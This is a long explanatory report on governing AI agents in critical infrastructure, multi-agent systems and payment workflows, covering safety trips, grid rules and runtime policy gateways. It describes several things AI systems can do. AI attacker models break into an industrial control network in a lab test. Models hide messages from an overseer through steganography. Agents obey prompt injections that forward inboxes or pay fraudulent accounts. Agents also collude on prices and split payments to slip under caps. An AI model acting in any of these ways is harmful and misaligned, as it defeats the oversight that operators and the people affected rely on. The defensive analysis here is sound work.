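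Stopping can be dangerous too. If the power company shuts down its station on a winter night, homes may lose heat, and the boiler still needs circulating water after the fuel stops because it stays hot. An off-switch for the agent is therefore useful only if something else takes over the agent's work.

### Three jobs in one storm

A storm brings a tree down on a power line, and three agents respond.

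The first agent summarises alarms. The control room has received 400 alarms in ten minutes, and the agent reports that the breakers at both ends of a line have opened. It has missed an alarm showing that one breaker stuck closed, so the line is still live. The agent changed nothing on the grid, but a dispatcher who trusts the summary might tell a repair crew that the power is off. The crew should still test the line before touching it.

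An agent that raises too many false warnings is also a problem, because operators may start to ignore its warnings. If 2 of 1,000 alarms in a day signal real danger and the agent wrongly flags 1% of the rest, operators get about ten false warnings along with the two real ones.

Another agent proposes a switching plan, which is a list of switches to open and close to isolate the damaged line and supply customers by another route. The order matters, because closing the new route too early could put power back into the broken line. An engineer can review the plan and software can simulate it, but both checks depend on the network diagram. If a crew added a temporary connection yesterday and nobody drew it in, the plan, the review and the simulation could all contain the same error.

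The last agent raises the boiler's setpoint to make up for lost supply. Nobody has to agree before the fuel valve moves.

| Agent | Possible mistake | What could still prevent harm | If the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises alarms | Omits the stuck breaker | The original alarms; the crew's own test | Operators read the alarms themselves |
| Proposes switching | Puts power into a line under repair | Engineer's review, simulation, locks on switches | Engineers write the plan, and some customers wait longer |
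| Changes a setpoint | Drives the pressure too high | Limits in the controller; a separate safety trip | The controller needs a target from somewhere else |

The action classes that Hsu and colleagues drafted for finance would work poorly in critical infrastructure. They class internal writes as reversible, and a setpoint change looks like an internal write. An operator can restore the old setpoint, but doing so doesn't repair physical damage the change has caused, such as a burst pipe.

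Most existing uses are closer to the first two agents. For example, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes using machine learning to give operators real-time recommendations that help them decide faster.

### Protection that the agent can't reach

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when needed. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508. In the boiler, a separate pressure sensor, a simple logic unit and a second fuel valve could form a trip that cuts the fuel at 115 bar. The trip shares no parts with the ordinary controller, and the agent can't change the trip's settings. A badly chosen setpoint should then cause a shutdown instead of an explosion.

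IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that acts no more than once a year, the level depends on how often the function fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failure each time it is needed | Dangerous failures in constant or frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
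| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

An agent can weaken this protection without altering it, by making the trip act more often. Suppose the boiler's trip fails 1 time in 200, which is within SIL 2. If the pressure reaches 115 bar once in ten years, the company can expect an uncontrolled overpressure about once in 2,000 years. If an agent pushes the pressure that high every year, the company can expect one about every 200 years. The company should therefore count how often the trip acts, including the times it works.

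The separation must also hold against attackers. Under IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards, operators group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them, called conduits. The company could put the agent in one zone, the boiler controller in another and the trip in a third. The conduit from the agent to the controller would carry only a new pressure target, and no conduit would lead from the agent to the trip.

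IEC 62443 has four security levels, which rise with the skill and resources of the attacker and are unrelated to SILs. A trip with excellent hardware offers little protection if an intruder can reprogram it. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

### Could an agent meet SIL 2?

If the company wants the setpoint agent itself to count as a SIL 2 function, the agent may cause at most one dangerous failure per million hours, because it runs continuously. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million hours, or 342 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. One dangerous failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

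A simulator could make the testing faster. With 1,000 copies running at normal speed, three million hours (about 342 years) would take 125 days. But every copy would have the same gaps. If the simulator didn't model a sensor freezing in cold weather, the agent could pass the whole test and then fail during its first winter in operation. The vendor might also release a new model before the test ended.

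The target looks much easier to meet for a function that is rarely needed, because SIL 2 then allows one failure in 100 uses, and about 300 error-free tests would support that. An agent that shuts down the boiler in an emergency could plausibly pass 300 simulated emergencies in an afternoon. But the simulations would have to resemble real emergencies, including ones nobody has thought of, and an attacker would look for a case the tests did not cover.

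Even passing would not be enough, because IEC 61508 also requires evidence of how developers specified, built and checked the software. This is because a software fault returns whenever the same conditions do, whereas a worn valve fails more or less at random. Nobody can trace each safety requirement to a part of a language model in the way the standard expects. The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

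It makes more sense to leave the safety function to the simple trip and require less reliability from the agent. IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, assumes that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours unless it was built to the safety standard. Showing that an agent is no worse than this would take about 300,000 hours of testing, or 125 days with 100 simulated copies. Making the tests realistic would still be a problem, but the trip would limit the damage from failures they missed.

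### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), took a similar position. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), their voluntary guidance, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they are unreliable and can invent facts.

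The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's equipment in levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, controllers at level 1, control-room systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes use data exported from the plant.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. The alarm and switching agents could both work from this exported data, with a person carrying the result back to the control room. The setpoint agent can't, because it has to send commands to the controller.

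For AI that controls equipment, CISA and its partners want a human in the loop, and they warn that problems may escalate before operators notice them. They also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor the AI system's results must be before they do so. Staff should check the system's outputs by other means, such as a vibration sensor or their own eyes and ears. The agencies add that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need when it fails.

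The worked example is weaker than the advice. In it, a fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that staff might replace parts too early. The example omits the risk of a missed failure, which could be far worse and which the hazard analysis described earlier would probably have found.

In May 2026, six of the countries' cyber agencies followed with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) as lead author. The agencies point out that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. In a summary, ASD's ACSC (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents step by step and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, high-impact actions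 should still need a person's approval.

By these standards, the power company could try the alarm agent now, provided operators still see the original alarms. It could use the switching agent if an engineer approves every plan. It would have to delay using the setpoint agent or have an operator confirm each change. Confirming each change would be slow, but it might suit a boiler that needs only a few changes a day.

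*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports ten voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. A plant has to add its own step for the physical process, because cutting off a rogue agent's access also stops whatever the agent was doing for the boiler.

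One of those three agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also working on an AI profile for critical infrastructure, which will be guidance for all infrastructure operators rather than a description of one agent. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk controls and tell suppliers what they require. It will address the need for systems that behave deterministically (the same input always gives the same result) and that fail safely or lose functions gradually.

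Language models are a poor fit for the determinism requirement because developers usually build some randomness into their answers. Sheh and Stanley nevertheless include among their examples agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails. For robots and autonomous vehicles, they suggest deterministic fail-safe controllers and redundant safety systems. An operator could combine the two ideas by letting an agent choose actions within limits enforced by a deterministic controller.

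### Grid rules follow the facility

North American power companies also face binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Companies must rate the cyber systems of the main grid as low, medium or high impact, and the rating determines which standards apply (Federal Register notice, 2026). The rating depends on the facility, so it wouldn't necessarily rise if the power company replaced an alarm summariser with an agent that controls the boiler.

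Low-impact systems are becoming a concern. A NERC vice president told the American Public Power Association that a growing share of important grid equipment is not covered by the medium- and high-impact standards. In March, FERC (2026) approved stronger protection for low-impact systems.

The rules have to allow some exceptions for old equipment, but also limit them. A separate final rule from FERC (2026), effective from 26 May, adapts the standards to virtual machines and other new technologies. Several of the revised requirements apply only "per system capability", which could exempt a controller that is too old to comply. FERC has told NERC to write clear criteria for these exceptions, including what a company must do instead.

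Language models also pose a problem for the CIP standards because many run in a vendor's cloud, while the standards were developed around equipment on the company's own premises. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is considering a parallel "100-series" of standards that would better suit cloud and outside services.

The other problem is that a model update might never trigger a utility's change process. The CIP-010 standard has companies record a baseline of each system's configuration and manage changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change a tool's behaviour without altering anything in the baseline.

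NERC doesn't yet treat AI as one of its main concerns. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a set of slides from July, reports an industry survey in which attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks. Supply chains and ransomware topped the list. The lower ranks may not mean much, because 43 of the 88 responses included complaints of fatigue at the number of risks. The question also covered only attacks on AI tools, not the tools' own mistakes. Buchanan lists several proposed changes to the standards, such as stronger login checks for remote access, but none are specific to AI.

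### Sixteen minutes to the control network

A laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen might change the survey respondents' answers. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models acting as attackers in an isolated OT lab with real equipment met every objective in all eight scenarios. In one measurement, they got from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when something blocked them.

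This test suggests that operators should no longer count on their odd mixture of old machines to slow intruders down, as they sometimes have. A person who reviews the logs every morning would be many hours too late. The 16 minutes is not a forecast, however, because the lab may have been easier or harder to enter than a particular plant, and a plant has staff who might notice the intrusion.

An attacker who took over the company's own setpoint agent might need even less time, because the agent can already reach the boiler controller. The limits on the conduit would then matter more than the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

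Eight successful attacks don't show how often a well-meaning agent would make a dangerous mistake. The power company could measure this by replaying several hundred past outages for the switching agent in a simulated network, including some with a mislabelled switch or a crew still at work. The company should count plans that would put power into a line where a crew is working separately from plans that would only restore power slowly.

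### What happens when the agent stops?

The company needs separate responses to a boiler failure and an agent failure. If the boiler's pressure gets too high, the safe state is to have the fuel off and the water circulating. Cutting all the power would also stop the pumps that circulate the water.

If only the agent fails, it is usually better for the ordinary controller to return the boiler to a setpoint that engineers chose in advance and hold it there until an operator takes over. Shutting down the boiler would be an overreaction, and the agent's last setpoint might be the mistake that made someone switch the agent off.

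Power lines may have no single safe state. Opening a breaker protects a repair crew but may cut power to a patient who depends on a breathing machine at home. A switching agent that is unsure should therefore leave the switches alone and call an engineer, who can weigh the two risks.

Manual operation is a weaker fallback than many plans assume. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) reports this figure in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, taking it from the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. Respondents probably had in mind wider losses than that of one agent, but a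 company still shouldn't write "manual control" in a profile unless its staff have recently operated the system manually.

Operators also need enough time to take over. Suppose the agent may set a target of up to 105 bar and the trip acts at 115. If a fault raises the pressure from 105 bar at 2 bar a minute, the trip will act in five minutes. An operator who needs eight minutes (two to notice the fault, four to understand it and two to act) will be too late. If engineers limit the fuel flow so that the pressure can't rise faster than 1 bar a minute, the operator will have ten minutes, which is enough.

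For the setpoint agent, the sector's additional fields might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the boiler agent |
|---|---|
| Physical function | Changes one boiler's pressure target; can't alter alarms or the safety trip |
| Process limits | Target between 95 and 105 bar; pressure can't rise faster than 1 bar a minute |
| Response time | Ten minutes from the upper limit to the trip; operators took eight in the last drill |
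| Independent protection | Fuel trip at 115 bar, SIL 2, with its own sensor and valve; date of last test |
| Network position | Reads copied data; sends targets through one gateway |
| Loss of the agent | After 60 seconds without a valid message, the controller returns to 100 bar |
| Safe state | Fuel off, water circulating |
| Manual fallback | Named shift crew; one full shift without the agent every three months |
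| Demands on protection | The company suspends the agent if it causes any trip |
| Grid rules | Impact rating; model version recorded alongside the CIP-010 baseline |

Some of these entries depend on the season. In July, the company can shut the station for a day and buy power from its neighbours. On a January evening, when the neighbours have none to spare, the same shutdown could black out a town. The agent might therefore get narrower limits in winter, even though the boiler is no more likely to burst.

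## What risks appear when agents interact?

Several agents can cause harm together even if each one stays within its own limits. They may combine their permissions to do something none of them could do alone, pass on one another's mistakes, all fail for the same reason, or cooperate at someone else's expense. A profile of a single agent can miss all of these risks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, explains that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. It describes six failure modes, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of questioning them.

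*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The paper also lists seven conditions that can lead to these failures, including private information, feedback loops and abilities that emerge only when agents are combined. It points out that developers still test AI systems mostly in isolation.

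### Three agents and one payment

Suppose a company splits its supplier payments among three agents. A reader agent extracts details from invoices and emails, a preparer turns them into a payment instruction, and a submitter releases finished instructions to the payment system. Companies have long divided work this way among employees so that nobody can steal money alone.

A criminal poses as a supplier and emails the company a new bank account number. The reader agent extracts the number, and the preparer copies it into a payment instruction, as it does for every invoice. The submitter checks that the instruction is complete and came from the preparer, then releases the payment to the criminal's account. No agent could have done this alone, because the reader can't prepare payments, the preparer can't release them and the submitter can't choose the account.

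The split protects the company less than it would with employees. A clerk who noticed the new account might phone the supplier, but the submitter only checks the form of the instruction and who sent it.

Hsu and colleagues use a similar chain as their example of an action that belongs to no single agent. They propose that the system's profile record which agents can communicate, who may delegate to whom, and how credentials pass between them. A new delegation path would normally invalidate the profile, even if every agent stayed the same.

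Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule for groups in the ARC framework. They give a group the highest tier of any of its members, because a high-risk agent can spread its effects to a low-risk one. This rule accounts for that spread but not for permissions that become dangerous in combination. The table shows plausible scores for the three agents on four of ARC's twelve dimensions. It assumes that staff have a few hours to cancel a payment and that no agent scores above 2 on the other eight dimensions.

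| Dimension | Reader | Preparer | Submitter | All three as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Systems within reach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chained actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

ARC's rule uses the highest score in the group, and all three agents score 2, so the group is in the medium tier. If the company scored the three as one agent, the group would have full authority to make payments and would be in the high tier.

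A 2 is defensible for the submitter because ARC reserves a 3 for "full" transaction authority, and the submitter can't choose the payee or the amount. A stricter reviewer might still give it a 3 when scored alone because it releases money, and the rule would then lead to the high tier too. A company that wanted a lower tier could keep splitting the job until every piece looked harmless.

Pooling the agents' permissions before scoring them would be safer, but it takes more work in a large organisation, because 40 agents form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Reviewers can save time by starting from a forbidden outcome, such as money reaching an unverified account, and working backwards to the agents that could carry out each step. For this payment, they would find that the submitter should check the account against a supplier register that neither of the other agents can edit.

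### Errors along a chain

Agents can also pass on accidental errors. Suppose a hospital's intake agent records a patient's weight in pounds as 154 but leaves out the unit. A dosing agent assumes kilograms and, at 1 milligram of blood thinner per kilogram, calculates a dose of 154 milligrams instead of 70. An ordering agent then checks whether the dose fits the weight in the chart, and it does. The check misses the error because it relies on the same weight entry as the calculation.

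As with the insurer's invoices, small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, and any error spoils the result, the chance of failure is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If a check after every step caught 90% of errors, the failure rate would fall to about 2%. In this calculation, a single check at the end with the same catch rate would do about as well. But it would come too late for a dose the patient had already received, and an error in the patient's weight is harder to notice once several records repeat it.

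The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of patient files are so badly scanned that every step fails on them, while the rest cause no errors. Each step still has a 1% error rate, but only 1% of tasks fail. A hospital should measure how often whole tasks fail, because it can't work this out from the error rate of each step.

Hammond and colleagues tested how facts degrade along a chain by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times, each time in a different style, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A hospital's agents should do much better, because the model is now very old and rewriting a text to be funny invites distortion. The hospital can also avoid much of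 the problem by giving each agent the original record, with "154 lb" on it, instead of another agent's summary.

### Why a second checker may add little

A company might respond to such errors by adding AI checkers. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1%. But if the same payments tend to fool both, far more will get through. For two checkers with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

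chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong payments and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss the same wrong payment is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 wrong payments, 55 would get past both checkers, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. When one checker misses a wrong payment, the other also misses it 55% of the time.

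A weaker checker can be more useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other checker. A fixed rule that misses 30% of wrong payments and one of the AI checkers would together let through 3% if their misses were independent. A phone call to the supplier could also help, because it doesn't depend on the model or the email.

An agent that checks another agent's work tends to make the same mistakes when both use the same model, instructions or data. For example, a second agent would have missed the outdated policy in Guda and colleagues' credit deployment if it had checked decisions against the same policy store.

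Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. These results don't show how often two payment checkers would both miss a fraud, but a company shouldn't treat agreement among three models as three independent opinions.

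### Different suppliers, same foundations

Companies often buy from several suppliers so that one supplier's failure won't stop their work. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion of cyber resilience by the regulator of Dubai's international financial centre, warns that different direct suppliers can all rely on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. The paper does not set out the regulator's policy.

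Suppose a hospital has a main scheduling agent and a backup from another vendor, and each is unavailable for 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. But if 35 of those hours come from failures of a cloud service that both vendors use, the hospital will have no agent for at least 35 hours a year. The hospital's contracts might not mention the shared service, because both vendors may use it through other companies.

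The most important shared service may be a small one. Hammond and colleagues note that the lines most likely to cause a power grid to collapse aren't necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Similarly, an outage at a minor login service could stop more agents than an outage of a famous model. A risk profile should therefore name the services each supplier depends on, at least for any agent that has a backup.

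However, even if every bank knew its own dependencies, only a regulator or another shared body could combine that information to see the whole pattern. The Dubai Financial Services Authority adds that defensive actions which protect one institution can amplify disruption when many institutions take them together. For instance, if every bank suspended a popular agent at the same moment because of a flaw, millions of customers might turn to phone lines that can't handle the calls.

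Reed and colleagues argue that traditional outsourcing rules don't deal adequately with this concentration. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act partly addresses it by extending financial regulation to critical technology suppliers. In July, Reed and colleagues expected the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would place similar duties on them.

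### Collusion without an agreement

Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, such as a deal between rival firms to keep prices high. Pricing software can keep prices high without any deal or communication between the firms. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of €0.10 a litre, earning €500. If one cuts its margin to €0.08 and sells another 2,000 litres as a result, it earns €560. But if the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, no customers switch and both earn €400. Software that learns from experience may therefore stop cutting prices.

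Something like this appears to have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues (2020), which found that margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors and by 28% in markets with two stations. In the original study, the 28% rise occurred where both stations used the software, while margins didn't change where only one did. This suggests interaction between the programs raised prices. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software.

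These programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, but two banks' agents could similarly learn to collude when they set loan rates or quote share prices. An investigator might find no plan to collude in their logs, and Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not cover collusion that nobody intended. They cite one study in which increasing the smallest amount by which a seller could change a price made collusion harder.

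Agents that exchange text could also cooperate in secret through steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), described by Hammond and colleagues, one model wrote an innocent-looking text containing a hidden message for another model, while an equally capable overseer tried to detect it. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do so. Nobody had trained the models to do this. They did better when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

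The researchers told the models to hide messages, so the experiment shows that models can do this but not that they would choose to. The success rates are out of date, and the improvement from model to model gives no reason to expect lower ones now. One possible defence is to rephrase each message before passing it on, which keeps the meaning but may destroy a hidden code. This isn't reliable, because watermarks, a similar kind of hidden signal, can survive rephrasing.

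Collusion matters inside a single company too, because a checker provides no protection if it cooperates with the agent it checks. *Colosseum* (2026) covers how to audit collusion among agents that are supposed to work together. The company in the payment example could reduce the opportunity for collusion by replacing free text with a fixed form. If the submitter receives only a supplier number, an amount and a date, there is little room for a hidden message. The form would also make it harder for a prompt injection in an email to reach the submitter.

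Agents with different goals can do harm without colluding. If two hospital wards each have an agent that keeps three beds free in case of a rush, six beds may stand empty while patients wait in the emergency department, even though each agent has served its own ward well. Feedback between agents can also produce absurd results. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other's prices.

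### Herds and bank runs

Harm can also spread across a whole sector. Reed and colleagues identify three such dangers: agents that behave alike, dependence on a few suppliers, and coordination failures that today's safeguards for the financial system weren't designed to handle. They present no case of AI agents causing a sector-wide crisis.

People often panic together without planning to, so the paper's claim that correlated human behaviour is always intentional is overstated. Its argument that agents could form a herd faster than people is stronger. Agents from many firms may reach the same decision at the same moment because they rely on similar models and data.

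This could also happen outside finance. If 100,000 home agents all start charging electric cars when the price of power drops at 11 p.m., and each charger draws 7 kilowatts, demand will jump by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. Each agent saves its owner money, but the grid operator has to find the extra supply at once. Randomly spreading the start times over the next two hours would avoid most of the jump.

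Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned of similar behaviour in financial markets in his 16 November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. He added that firms do not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

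Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. They worried about cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a possible slowdown in AI earnings. The warnings about agents come from Barr's speech, not the survey. The 87% figure measures concern, not the likelihood of a crisis.

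The table separates what has happened from what could happen.

| Risk | Observed | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Trading herds | US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour in May 2010, when much simpler trading software was in use | Similar AI models react to the same news and destabilise a market |
| Shared suppliers | A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, including some at banks and hospitals | A failure in one AI model or its cloud stops agents across a sector |
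| Agents in customers' accounts | Major banks have found agents trying to act without authorisation that the banks could verify | Such agents cause losses at many banks at once |
| Bank runs | Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, without AI agents | Agents drain a bank within minutes |

A bank run is possible because a bank lends out much of the money its customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. Suppose a bank can quickly raise $1.5 billion in cash, and its 200,000 customers with AI agents have deposited an average of $10,000 each, or $2 billion in total. If a tenth of these customers withdraw their money each day, the bank will pay out $200 million a day, and its cash will last about a week. In that time, the bank could borrow more and regulators could step in.

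AI agents acting for a bank's customers could cause a run if they all watch for higher interest rates elsewhere or signs of trouble at the bank. If a bad earnings report appeared at 10 a.m., most of the agents could request transfers within minutes. The bank would run short of cash that morning, and news of the withdrawals would set off more agents. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026, in Chinese), Barr warned that a run lasting only minutes could overwhelm both the usual ways of managing a bank's cash and regulators' attempts to intervene.

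There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. US deposit insurance would also fully cover the average balance of $10,000 in the example, so customers would have little reason to pull their money out. A sensible agent would take the insurance into account, but one that only looked for higher interest might move the money anyway.

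Inertia is the weaker of Crosman's two reasons in the long run, because people who would never compare interest rates themselves may let an agent do it. Technical hurdles are more dependable for now, because transfer limits and login checks slow an agent down even if its owner has told it to hurry, and many customers haven't given an agent access to their accounts.

Barr suggests safeguards such as checking that the customer consented to each specific action and placing technical limits on what agents can do. Consent checks would help with the unverified agents that banks have already found, but they would do little to stop a bank run, because customers may have authorised every withdrawal.

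Limits on speed would help more, but if a bank delays withdrawals by agents, customers may take the delay as a sign that it is short of cash. Agents at other banks might react to the same sign. A bank should therefore agree on such limits with its regulator and announce them well before any trouble. Its profile for outside agents could state how much money they can withdraw in an hour across all customers and what share of deposits they can reach. The bank should recalculate both figures regularly, because customers can connect thousands of new agents without the bank changing anything in its own systems.

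## How can limits be enforced while an agent is running?

An organisation can enforce an agent's limits by putting a software checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. A risk profile's ban on paying unknown suppliers, for example, offers no protection unless software blocks those payments.

### One payment, step by step

The insurer's invoice agent pays registered suppliers once a clerk has approved each payment. Suppose it has matched a $12,000 invoice from a cleaning company and now calls its payment tool. An enforcement system could handle the call in six steps:

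1. Intercept the call. It goes to a gateway instead of the payment system. The call has a tool name and labelled values, such as the account and amount, so software can read it without interpreting prose.
2. Establish identity and authority. The gateway checks which agent sent the call and on whose behalf.
3. Gather the facts. The gateway gets the supplier's account from the register, the day's total from the payment system and the clerk's approval from the approval log. It takes none of these from the agent.
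4. Evaluate the rules.
5. Allow the payment, change it, hold it for a person or refuse it.
6. Record the proposal, the facts, the version of the rules and the result.

Changing a payment needs the most care. The gateway might reasonably move a payment to the next day if the daily limit has been reached. It shouldn't cut a $24,000 payment to $20,000 to fit under a cap, because the clerk never approved that amount and the supplier would be underpaid. After any change, the gateway has to notify the agent, or the agent will base its later steps on a payment that never happened.

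Authority is harder to establish when one agent hands work to another. Guda and colleagues point out that if a second agent's results influence a credit decision, the audit trail may no longer show clearly which agent made the decision.

This step is impossible when an agent logs in with its user's password. In November, Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, warned consumers against giving agents their login details (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS is developing a "know your agent" protocol that should help banks determine what an agent may do and the limits of its access, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026).

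### Why the check sits outside the model

If the insurer wrote "never pay more than $20,000" in the model's instructions, the model would probably comply most of the time. It could still exceed the limit, because it processes that sentence, the invoice and the supplier's email as one stream of text, and it can respond differently to the same text on different days.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that summarises a user's recent emails and posts the summary to Slack. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An agent that obeys can still post the summary afterwards, so the user sees a finished task and doesn't notice the theft. If no rule permits the agent to send email, a gateway blocks the forwarding regardless of how the model interpreted the message.

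This works because all of an agent's outside effects go through tool calls. The gateway can't prevent harm caused by what the agent says, such as a misleading summary of a contract given to the clerk. *Progent* acknowledges this limit in its discussion, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) treats it as a primary weakness of the design.

The gateway should also hold the password to the payment system, so that the agent never has it. Isolating credentials like this is already common, according to *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal for discussion, not an adopted internet standard). The draft also mentions sandboxes, lists of approved connections and permissions for each tool. It calls these controls necessary but incomplete, because an agent can now reach a payment system through several tools and other agents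 without a person making any of the decisions along the way.

The insurer must also decide what happens if the gateway breaks down. Microsoft's documentation for its agent-governance software lists "Fail Closed on Errors" among its design decisions. Failing closed means treating an error in the check as a refusal. This suits supplier payments because most can wait an hour.

### A policy for the invoice agent

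The insurer's limits fit into a few lines:

```
Refuse every tool call unless a rule allows it.

Allow release_payment if all of these hold:
  PAYEE     the account matches the supplier's entry in the register
  CAP       the amount is no more than $20,000
  TOTAL     released today + queued today + this amount <= $100,000
  APPROVAL  the clerk approved this supplier, account and amount

If only TOTAL fails, hold the payment until the next working day.
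```

Suppose that $78,000 is already in the queue at 2 p.m. and the clerk has approved each of the following payments.

| Proposed payment | Rules that fail | Result | Day's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to the cleaning company | None | Allow | $90,000 |
| $9,000 to an account outside the register | PAYEE | Refuse | $90,000 |
| $24,000 to a registered law firm | CAP and TOTAL | Refuse | $90,000 |
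| $14,000 to a registered printer | TOTAL | Hold until tomorrow | $90,000 |

TOTAL has to include queued payments because the insurer's money doesn't leave until 4 p.m. If the gateway counted only released money, the total would stay at zero all day and the limit would never apply. The gateway must also allow each payment and add it to the total in a single step. Otherwise, two $8,000 payments that arrive together could both be checked against a total of $90,000 and both pass, bringing the total to $106,000.

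### The split payment

Like the bank's $5,000 approval trigger, CAP can miss a split payment. Suppose the day's total is only $30,000 when the gateway refuses the $24,000 payment to the law firm, and the agent then proposes two payments of $12,000. Each is under the cap, and together they raise the day's total to only $54,000, so the firm gets the full amount if the clerk approves both.

CAP misses the split because it depends on one payment at a time:

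allow if amount ≤ $20,000

For the second payment, this test gives the same answer whether or not the first one happened. A lower cap wouldn't help, since the agent could propose more payments. The rule has to include what came before:

allow if (already paid or queued for this invoice) + amount ≤ $20,000

The first $12,000 passes. The second would bring the sum to $24,000, so the gateway refuses it.

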